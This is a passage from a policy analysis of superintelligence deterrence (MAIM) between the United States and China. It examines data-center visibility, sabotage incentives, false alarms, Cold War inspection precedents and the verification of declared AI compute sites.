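1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons its rivals could not counter, and might even disable their nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rivals could not trust a promise that it would use the system peacefully.
3. They would therefore sabotage a project that seemed close to superintelligence, starting with mild measures and escalating if those failed.
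4. They would be able to do so, because frontier AI development needs large, expensive sites that are hard to hide or protect.
5. A state that expected sabotage would avoid racing, or agree to limits that others could check.

Sabotage requires the most knowledge, because the attackers would have to notice the project, judge how close it was to success and find out where it was running. Deterrence also depends on visibility, because a state has to believe that its rivals can see its project. If Chinese leaders thought that American intelligence could not tell who used the campuses at Ulanqab, the threat of sabotage would restrain them less. MAIM should therefore work less well against the country that is harder to see into.

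The clearest proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define as fully autonomous AI research and development. They say other states would clearly be justified in disrupting a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI. From outside, though, a data center doing this would look much like one answering customers' questions.

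MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from a research institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, raises two problems with this trigger. First, AI already speeds up AI research, and the speedup grows gradually, so a developer could approach full automation in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Second, the threat of sabotage under MAIM is meant to give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state might need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

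Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about vague threats, but a rival might not notice an intelligence recursion, while everyone would notice a grid failure.

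### The critics' case and the replies

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why governments may fail to see what MAIM requires them to see:

- Chips, data centers and computing capacity are an imperfect guide to progress, because a developer can also advance through better algorithms, model designs or uses of data.
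- Progress may come in sudden bursts, too fast for intelligence agencies to detect and interpret.
- Many companies develop AI, often at several sites each. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models.
- The spying that MAIM needs could itself cause a confrontation, since an agency that watches a rival's project can also steal from it.

Arnold's main example is R1, the model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it for much less than American frontier models cost, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. R1 is good evidence that a government can misjudge a developer it is already watching, but weaker evidence that a developer could reach superintelligence without large data centers. It narrowed the American lead without ending it, and DeepSeek has since planned a gigawatt of computing capacity.

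Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, doubt that either government could carry out the threat to sabotage the other's AI program. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarizes their argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They argue that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack. In their view, both sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also question whether the threat would deter anyone, because a state that stopped its AI program to avoid sabotage would lose the program anyway.

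Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they argue that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would reduce them through talks, inspections and gradual escalation. Even a state determined to race would have to spend money protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

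Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not make Chinese or American projects any easier to see. But the threat of sabotage could make them harder to see, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree not to protect their projects too heavily. A state would take a big risk by agreeing to this while it was unsure what its rival was doing.

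In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. They list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, such as being able to see an attack coming and knowing who launched it. They judge that MAIM clearly lacks four and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this is the wrong standard, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

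That answers several of the seven objections, but it makes the visibility problem worse, because a state that acts first relies on a forecast, while one that retaliates is responding to something that has already happened. In Iran, international inspectors had visited declared sites for years and could measure how far Iran had enriched its uranium. Nobody has a comparable measurement for an AI project. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

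### American openness

American openness seems to make the country's clusters easier to attack. A foreign analyst can often find a site's address, approximate size and schedule in public documents, and sometimes its tenant. The United States also has more clusters to find, with almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

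Permits and press releases save a foreign intelligence service time and money and help it check its estimates, but a major power with its own satellites would find a gigawatt campus without them. Iran hit two Amazon data centers in the Gulf even though Amazon does not generally publish their addresses.

This reply is weaker for what happens inside the building. No satellite could have shown that Anthropic had rented the first Colossus site, or that SpaceX was training Grok-5 at Colossus 2, but the companies disclosed both. American openness therefore does little to help an attacker find a building, but it can help considerably in identifying which building houses a particular company's project.

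Arnold worries more about espionage than about public documents. He thinks Chinese developers are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. China has fewer limits on domestic surveillance, and its companies have to assist the government on request, while security at Western AI developers was "shockingly lax" in August 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that most developers had poor security and count this among the reasons MAIM is feasible. If security is still poor, Chinese intelligence may be able to learn who uses an American site without using public records, so stricter permit rules would not keep that information secret.

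### Chinese opacity

Opacity could protect Chinese clusters from an attacker that wanted to stop one developer and spare everyone else. How much it would help depends on how sure the attacker was about each site, and small doubts add up quickly across several sites.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that American analysts have named the user of each of three Chinese sites, and that each name independently has a 70 percent chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so the analysts are probably wrong about at least one site. To be 90 percent sure of all three, they would need to be more than 96 percent sure of each.

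Real judgments are often not independent. Several reports on DeepSeek's plans in Ulanqab, for example, may go back to the same few unnamed people. If all three names in the illustration came from one source that was either completely right or wrong, the analysts would have a 70 percent chance of being right about all three sites. They would also have a 30 percent chance of being wrong about all three, compared with less than 3 percent if the judgments were independent. Several reports that agree can therefore make a government more confident than it should be.

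A cautious government might not attack on such odds, but a frightened one might assume the worst, as the United States did about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, they estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers. The mistake contributed to a large American missile program but not to an attack. Secrecy can therefore inflate a rival's estimates, but this case doesn't settle whether inflated estimates lead to war.

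Secrecy can also lead an attacker to hit the wrong building. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. American officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had its location wrong, partly because their maps were out of date. China did not accept that explanation. The intended target was a known organization in a European capital. In Ulanqab, the United States would have to choose among neighboring data centers whose users it might know only from rumors, and Apple is one of the companies there.

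### Concentration

The number of important sites may matter more than their secrecy. According to Epoch AI, the five largest AI data centers in its database, all American, had about 4.4 GW of IT power at the end of November 2026, or 28 percent of the 15.7 GW at all 99 sites. The five have a combined computing capacity of 4.85 million H100 equivalents, nearly twice the official total for all of China in July if Chinese officials were counting 16-bit arithmetic.

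The 28 percent figure overstates how concentrated the world's computing capacity is, because the database covers only 46 percent of that capacity by Epoch AI's best estimate. At that level of coverage, the five sites hold about 13 percent of the world total, if power is a fair stand-in for computing capacity. Given Epoch AI's uncertainty about coverage, the share could be anywhere from 8 to 22 percent.

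Despite this concentration, China could not catch up by destroying a few buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, and it would still have about six times as much if it lost all five sites. China has no known sites of comparable size. Its three sites in the database together have about a sixth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

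A single AI project can be much more concentrated than a country's whole AI industry. Developers put the chips for a large training run close together, so a project may depend on one or two campuses. Concentration therefore matters more under MAIM, where the threat is to individual projects, than in a war against the whole industry. The RAND researchers' figure of hundreds of targets fits such a war better.

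But secrecy about where a single project is located can still cancel much of the advantage that an attacker gets from concentration. A government that knew a project was at one of five campuses, but not which one, would have to attack all five to be sure of hitting it. That would be a much larger operation, and it would probably hit several companies that had nothing to do with the project.

The other reply is that a developer can recover. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it, because developers can return to saved versions of a model and use chips elsewhere. The MIRI essay's author had taken part in exercises in which players acting as the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither had to stop. A few games with invented rules are only weak evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, maintain that current AI development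 is vulnerable, since the chips are expensive, their supply chains are fragile, and protecting everything would take time a developer needs for research.

Concentration is also a problem in peacetime. In October 2025, a fault at an Amazon data center in northern Virginia disrupted banks, logistics and government operations. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* uses the outage to argue for spreading American data centers across more regions. The outage shows how much depends on a few places, but it was an accident in ordinary cloud services, so it doesn't show how an AI developer would cope with an attack.

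### Who uses the chips, and how much warning there is

If each government can find the other's large buildings, the remaining differences are mainly in attribution and warning time. A government can watch a new campus being built for a year or more before the chips start running. But it may get no warning when a developer switches an existing campus from serving customers to training a new model or to automated AI research.

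How much warning a government would need depends on how fast AI could improve once it was doing AI research itself. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, has suggested that this recursive improvement could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, which they consider plenty of time to respond.

In both countries, the public is slow to learn who uses a data center and for what. The press took 14 months to connect Amazon's Indiana campus with Anthropic. After DeepSeek's first job advertisements in Ulanqab, it took five months to work out what the chips were for. A recursion that took a year could be over in either country before outsiders worked out whose chips were involved.

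Governments would probably attribute sites faster than the public, but nobody outside them knows how much faster. This is the best reply to the claim that the real difference between the two countries is attribution. Public sources document that difference well, but American intelligence may have closed much of it. Attribution also fails at some American sites.

China's AI capabilities may be easier to observe than America's. Arnold points out that leading Chinese developers increasingly release their models openly, so American researchers can download and test them. American companies disclose more about their data centers but don't release their best models for download. A Chinese analyst might therefore know where an American model was trained without knowing how capable it was, while an American analyst might have the opposite problem with a Chinese model.

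Even so, the evidence supports this claim better than the claim that American sites are easier to locate. In practice, the American government would have less public information to tell a dangerous Chinese project from an ordinary one, and it might learn of the project later.

### False alarms

A false alarm occurs when a government wrongly concludes that a rival is close to superintelligence. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer a sudden surge, when China is really preparing a national cloud service. DeepSeek's planned campus in Ulanqab, whose first chips are reportedly meant for serving customers, could cause a similar mistake.

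Openness can cause false alarms too. A Chinese analyst who trusted American companies' announcements would sometimes overestimate their progress, as with xAI's schedule for Colossus 2. Executives also talk publicly about AI that speeds up AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei saying that a temporary lead could become a "durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI. A worried reader in Beijing could take that as the plan that should trigger sabotage under MAIM.

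False alarms are hard to avoid when real threats are rare, even for a capable intelligence agency. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival has 50 large AI sites and one of them houses a dangerous project. The agency has a 90 percent chance of flagging the dangerous site and a 5 percent chance of flagging each harmless one. On average, it will flag about two and a half harmless sites, so a flagged site has only about a 27 percent chance of being the dangerous one.

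Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is for a state to escalate gradually, beginning with small disruptions and diplomatic warnings. A mistake would then do less harm, and the other side would have time to explain itself. That should help, provided both sides agree on what counts as small. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. American officials might mistake a Chinese operation intended as a warning for the start of something larger, and Chinese officials are equally capable of misreading an American one.

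### Missed projects

A government can also fail to notice a dangerous project in time. It is unlikely to miss an entire frontier AI data center, but it could misjudge what a known site is doing or overlook a Chinese developer's training run on rented chips in Malaysia.

Analysts can also see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives this as one reason China might not react to an American project. Influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could have an accurate list of American data centers and still be taken by surprise.

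How much a missed project matters depends on how quickly a lead grows. Mazarr expects superintelligence to develop through many small steps and to arrive in some fields much earlier than in others, so no single moment would give a country total dominance. On that view, a government that missed one advance would have time to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Much of their disagreement with Mazarr about whether deterrence is necessary comes from these different forecasts.

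Analysts who try to miss fewer projects tend to raise more false alarms. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had a much larger nuclear weapons program than Western intelligence had realized. That failure made American analysts reluctant to underestimate Iraq again. In 2002 they judged that it was rebuilding the program, and the United States invaded the next year. Inspectors then found no active program. Iraq's secrecy had contributed to both mistakes.

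### How a government that is behind might reason

A calculation shows why fear of having missed a rival's project could lead a government to attack. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is about to gain a decisive lead, and *q* the probability that an attack would prevent it. Let *D* be the loss the government expects if the rival dominates it, and *C* the loss it expects from attacking, including from retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *D* is greater than *C*, that is, if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*q* × *D*).

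Suppose a government considers domination by a rival ten times as bad as the consequences of attacking, and thinks an attack has a 50 percent chance of working. It would then attack if it saw more than a 20 percent chance that the rival was about to gain a decisive lead. If it were only 70 percent sure that it had the right site, its chance of success would fall to 35 percent, and the threshold would rise to about 29 percent.

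The harm expected from retaliation has a much larger effect. If a government considers domination by its rival only twice as bad as the consequences of attacking, and the chance of success is 50 percent, even being certain that the rival is ahead would not justify an attack. Leaders don't make decisions with formulas like this and couldn't put reliable numbers into it. But it suggests fear of nuclear war protects data centers far more than uncertainty about their tenants does.

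Delaney's review gives rough probabilities for a case in which the United States leads in AI and China considers sabotage:

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | About 70% |
| If so, China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

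Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent for the outcome that MAIM predicts. The same numbers imply about a 17 percent chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China acts and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's personal estimates, and Delaney acknowledges that the premises affect each other. China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to fight.

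A country that is behind in AI also has alternatives to an attack. China might expect to catch up quickly, or to steal the finished model, as Delaney points out. It might accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on American AI. Russia has fewer options because it cannot compete in AI, and Delaney suggests that it may have more reason than China to use sabotage. A discussion of only the United States and China could therefore overlook the most likely attacker.

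The United States could also be the side considering a strike. It has far more computing capacity than China, and satellites can confirm that. An American president would therefore be most alarmed by signs of a Chinese breakthrough that didn't depend on computing capacity, such as a much better algorithm. Satellites couldn't confirm or rule out such a breakthrough, and Chinese secrecy would make it harder to find reassuring evidence.

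The United States also has the bases and aircraft to threaten targets in China with conventional weapons, whereas China has few conventional ways to reach the American interior. American officials might therefore consider a physical attack feasible when Chinese officials would not. A country that is ahead in AI could also have its own motive to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether advanced AI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

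Each government would also have to consider what the other was thinking. Arnold describes a spiral in which one side believes its rival will attack as soon as it sees a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first. This could happen even if neither side wanted a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient. An attack would then achieve less, which should reduce the pressure to move first.

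So far, neither government appears to think this way. According to Mazarr, American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. A war that began for other reasons could quickly change their thinking. Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Much of the damage from starting a war would already have been done, and a government that wanted only to weaken its enemy would hardly need to know whose models were running in which building.

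## Should either country hide or disclose more?

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which became known as Open Skies. Open Skies is the closest Cold War precedent for an exchange of information about AI data centers, because one side already published far more than the other.

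### Open Skies

Boulden (1990) writes in *Open Skies* that American officials assumed Soviet pilots would learn little about such an open country that Moscow did not already know. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles came to support the plan because it offered "drama and substance" at no risk to the United States. The advisers who designed the plan also meant it to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If Moscow refused, Washington could conclude that it was not serious and increase American military spending.

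The Soviet Union was a closed society, so American photographs would have shown much that its government kept secret. As the Stimson Center puts it, the United States had more to gain than to lose from mutual transparency. Eisenhower recalled that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called the idea a "bald espionage plot". In 1957 the Soviet government charged that American commanders wanted to locate its main industrial and communications centers to prepare for war. It also objected that the plan required no one to give up weapons and left out American bases abroad.

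Boulden considers the plan's one-sidedness the most important obstacle. McGeorge Bundy, who later became national security adviser, found no evidence that anyone behind the proposal had thought of offering Moscow something in return. Negotiators then discussed smaller zones, including one with about 7.1 million square kilometers on each side, but equal areas contained unequal numbers of military sites. In 1958 the Soviet Union vetoed a US proposal for an Arctic zone. By then American U-2 spy planes were already photographing Soviet territory without permission, and satellites later took over much of the work. Moscow opposed the principle that a country's whole territory should be open to observation flights until November 1991, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

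The United States and China can already photograph each other's data centers from space without an agreement, so an equivalent exchange today would have to cover what satellites cannot see, mainly who uses the chips and for what. American companies have already published some of this, so China would again give up more than it received. Washington could try to balance the exchange by offering details of what closed American models can do, since many Chinese models are already open for anyone to test, but American companies would probably resist.

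### How inspection can help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that mistrust alone should not prevent agreements, because a state that fears cheating can ask for inspections and a state that isn't cheating can accept them. But inspectors also learn other things, such as how to attack the site. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to catch a cheater without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking.

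Their model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret arms program succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that the other side detects a program that has not yet succeeded. Let *G* be the cheater's gain from success, *k* the cost of the program, and *S* the value that the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war. If later payoffs count as much as immediate ones, a state will not cheat secretly as long as:

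[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the state's expected loss from being found out, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *λ* is 20 percent, *S* is 10, *k* is 1 and *G* is 40. The other side would need at least a 63 percent chance of detecting the program. If success were worth only 20, a 13 percent chance would be enough. By this reasoning, an agreement on superintelligence would need very close monitoring, because both its supporters and its critics have in mind a prize that could be decisive.

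Iraq is the clearest case of the trade-off preventing an agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in the 1990s largely to protect himself. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had something to hide.

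Governments have also found ways around the problem. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships because spies could easily count them, but they failed to limit aircraft because they couldn't tell civilian factories from military ones. In the 1980s, American negotiators first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realized they could not accept the same access to their own. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others.

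Coe and Vaynman's two interwar cases are useful comparisons for data centers, although the researchers don't discuss data centers themselves. A large data center is as easy to count as a battleship, but the work its chips do is harder to classify, much like the output of an aircraft factory. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be less risky for a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites than for a closed country with military ones. That suggests the United States has less to lose from inspections than China, although the difference may be small where companies own the sites in both countries. The Pentagon also relies on some commercial models, so an inspector at an American site might come across military secrets.

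Hendrycks and colleagues apply the trade-off to AI. They suggest that an AI system could inspect a developer's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating destabilizing new models. This would resemble the INF sensor, but they acknowledge that the idea is speculative. Each government would have to trust that the system reported only the agreed verdict and that the other government had not tampered with it.

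### The American options

The United States could keep its permits open, redact technical details or classify whole sites, but none of these would hide a large building from China. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes data centers as costly to conceal. Secrecy would make more difference against a terrorist group with little money or expertise, but even that group could buy an image of the site or ask people in the nearest town.

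Open permits mainly save foreign analysts time and improve their estimates of a site's power, but the people who live nearby need them more. If permits became secret, more communities would have to count turbines with thermal cameras, as people did in Southaven, and would find it harder to challenge a regulator's decision in court.

Closing the permits would also deprive researchers, such as those at Epoch AI, of a way to check the estimates they make from satellite images. Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain points out in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that insiders have proprietary data on AI that many other people lack. Without the permits, that gap would widen, while China would still have its satellites. Members of Congress and state officials would lose an independent check on what companies tell them.

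Regulators could withhold detailed floor plans and security arrangements while leaving a site's location, size, emissions and water use public. Residents seldom need the floor plans or security details, but an attacker might. Neighbors and regulators do need to know how many generators a site has and how much they can pollute. Congress would probably have to change the Clean Air Act before regulators could hide the emissions figures, and even then satellites could count much of the equipment.

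Classification would have the greatest drawbacks. Lenders want to know who will pay the rent, and investors in a public company are entitled to know about its most important properties. A classified site would also need employees with security clearances. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies and say that many other employees would struggle to get clearances. They expect that removing these people would drive talent abroad. Classification might protect some secrets inside the building, but neighbors could still see the building and satellites could still photograph it.

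Companies could also say less about which campus trains their models. SpaceX named Colossus 2 in its filing, but a developer could usually tell investors that it was training a new model without naming the site. This would deny attackers information that satellites cannot provide and permits seldom reveal, without withholding anything residents need to assess pollution or electricity prices.

Even this restraint has a drawback, because Chinese officials who can't tell where an American developer trains its models may suspect every large site. The United States would have to decide whether it worried more about a precise attack on one project or a broader attack based on a mistake. For now the case for hiding more is weak, since it would certainly burden Americans and might gain the government little against its most capable rival.

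### What China gains and risks by secrecy

China has more reason for secrecy than the United States, because uncertainty about who uses its largest sites could discourage an attack aimed at a single project. But if American intelligence already knows who the users are, China's secrecy mostly misleads the American public and Congress, who may still push the government toward a harsher policy.

Secrecy can also hide weakness. Coe and Vaynman report that the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections in 1932 partly because Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it did not want other countries to find out. Chinese officials could have similar reasons to hide idle racks and chip shortages. Full disclosure might also expose smuggled Nvidia chips and lead to tighter American export controls.

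The disadvantage of secrecy is that a worried rival may mistake weakness for hidden strength. In the extreme case of Iraq, this mistake led to the American invasion in 2003. China has nuclear weapons, so an invasion is unrealistic. More likely consequences are a faster American buildup, stricter controls on chips, or sabotage of a site that only serves customers. If DeepSeek really intends to use its first chips in Ulanqab to run finished models, China would benefit from credibly disclosing that.

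An announcement alone would persuade few people in Washington, because a government with a dangerous project would say the same thing. Statements that carry a penalty for lying are more credible. For example, VNET could name the main customer of its Ulanqab campus in its American securities filings. Chinese secrecy rules might prevent this, and even an accurate name would not prove what the chips were doing.

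Another problem with partial disclosure is that if China identified every site that only served customers, foreign analysts would look more closely at the rest. A government with one secret project would therefore be reluctant to name the harmless sites. China could reduce this problem by disclosing the users of all its large sites but not their workloads. China would then lose some protection against a selective attack, so it would probably want the United States to accept a similar obligation.

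### Declared sites and inspections

An agreement could begin with each government listing its large AI data centers, including each site's location, the owner and main users of its chips, and its approximate computing capacity. The other government could use satellites to check the location, construction and power. Satellites could not confirm the users or the chips, so inspectors would have to visit some sites.

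Inspections could start fairly soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Operators can change workloads between visits, so inspections would be better at confirming that chips exist than at establishing how they are used throughout the year. The study also cites an earlier assessment that the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, were not yet feasible.

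*Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows another method from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors compare a building with its declared design. At a data center, this could reveal a hidden room full of chips. Security cameras could show whether anyone had moved the declared chips, and suppliers' records could point to equipment sent to an undeclared site. But an attacker would also want a detailed building design, so the two governments would have to decide who could see it and whether inspectors could take copies home.

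*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes requires companies to build special verification equipment and install it in data centers. But a few years is a long time in this industry. If the record for computing capacity at a single site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold in three years.

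### Finding what a government leaves off the list

A declared list is of limited use if a country can hide a large site. Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. That is probably right for a huge campus with visible cooling, but Koopmanschap and Barten show how the evidence weakens at smaller sizes:

| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
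|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container | Found at many commercial buildings |

The 10 MW threshold comes mainly from one image classifier. It recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish a precise limit, and the operators were not trying to hide these sites.

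Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide. A site of 100,000 H100e would have about 7 percent of Colossus 2's estimated capacity, but about 80 percent of the estimated capacity of VNET's campus in Ulanqab. A hidden site of that size would therefore be a larger share of China's total capacity than of America's. Whether it could support a dangerous project depends on how efficient AI development becomes.

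They also estimate that about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide have no traceable owner, and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The real maximum is probably much lower, because one government would need to have collected nearly all the missing chips in one place to reach that size. The estimate also counts chips, not H100e, and some of the missing chips may be much slower than an H100.

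Investigators can also look for data centers by their electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the demand of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 MW, which could stand out on a power grid. It notes that a state might generate this power secretly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce amounts of the same order of magnitude. It also reports that chips' performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. If that continued for three years, the same computing capacity would need only about 32 MW.

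Chinese chips would make concealment somewhat harder. At the efficiency that Epoch AI estimates for VNET's campus, 100,000 H100e would need about 180 MW of IT power. If the Chinese government wanted a small secret site, it would have a good reason to put its best foreign chips there.

Governments could also look in less obvious places, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an underwater training cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips. Power and cooling seemed feasible, but repairs would be very difficult. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta had an unexpected interruption about once every three hours. The researchers consider an underwater site less likely than one built underground or disguised as ordinary industry, and they expect it to be most visible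 during construction and maintenance.

Tracking chips from the factory could make the search easier. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new AI chip went to a monitored site, investigators would only have to find chips made before the agreement. Few companies make advanced chips and the memory and machinery they require, so this is more practical than searching every industrial building. But China would have to let others monitor its chip factories, and the United States would have to accept checks on its own supply. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address sovereignty or explain how the two governments would verify each other's enforcement.

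These studies therefore support an agreement on very large sites more strongly than they support a promise that no secret AI project exists. Governments could start by declaring sites above 100 MW and checking the declarations by satellite before agreeing on inspections. Exchanging the names of the sites' users would add more than exchanging addresses again. Changes in domestic politics may affect when such a deal becomes possible, which New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* describes as a theme of Vaynman's later work.

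### Would remote sites be safer?

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose building large AI data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with many missile silos, so that fewer civilians would be nearby in an attack. This would not require either country to disclose more, although a large campus in an empty landscape might be easier to notice.

Remote sites still need power lines, workers and housing. Nearly 30,000 people were working on construction in Ulanqab's high-tech zone in October 2026, so even a site chosen for its open land may not stay empty.

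A harder objection is that fewer expected deaths could make an attack more acceptable to leaders considering one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a government superintelligence project in a desert compound would be easy to see by satellite and vulnerable to a preemptive attack. They don't count this vulnerability against remote siting in general, because MAIM depends on each side being able to disable the other's project. Someone who doubts that threats to do so keep the peace has less reason to accept the vulnerability.

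If remote siting reduced deaths from an attack by 90 percent, it would save lives on average unless it made an attack at least ten times as likely. That calculation leaves out retaliation. A strike on an isolated data center could start a war that killed far more people than the strike, so even a small increase in the chance of an attack might lead to more deaths on average than remote siting prevented.

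Burying data centers is an alternative, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and make later expansion very difficult. Brookings also lists underground construction among costly defenses that may not reliably protect a site or its power supply. The excavation would still be visible, and a rival might wonder why a commercial data center needed so much protection.
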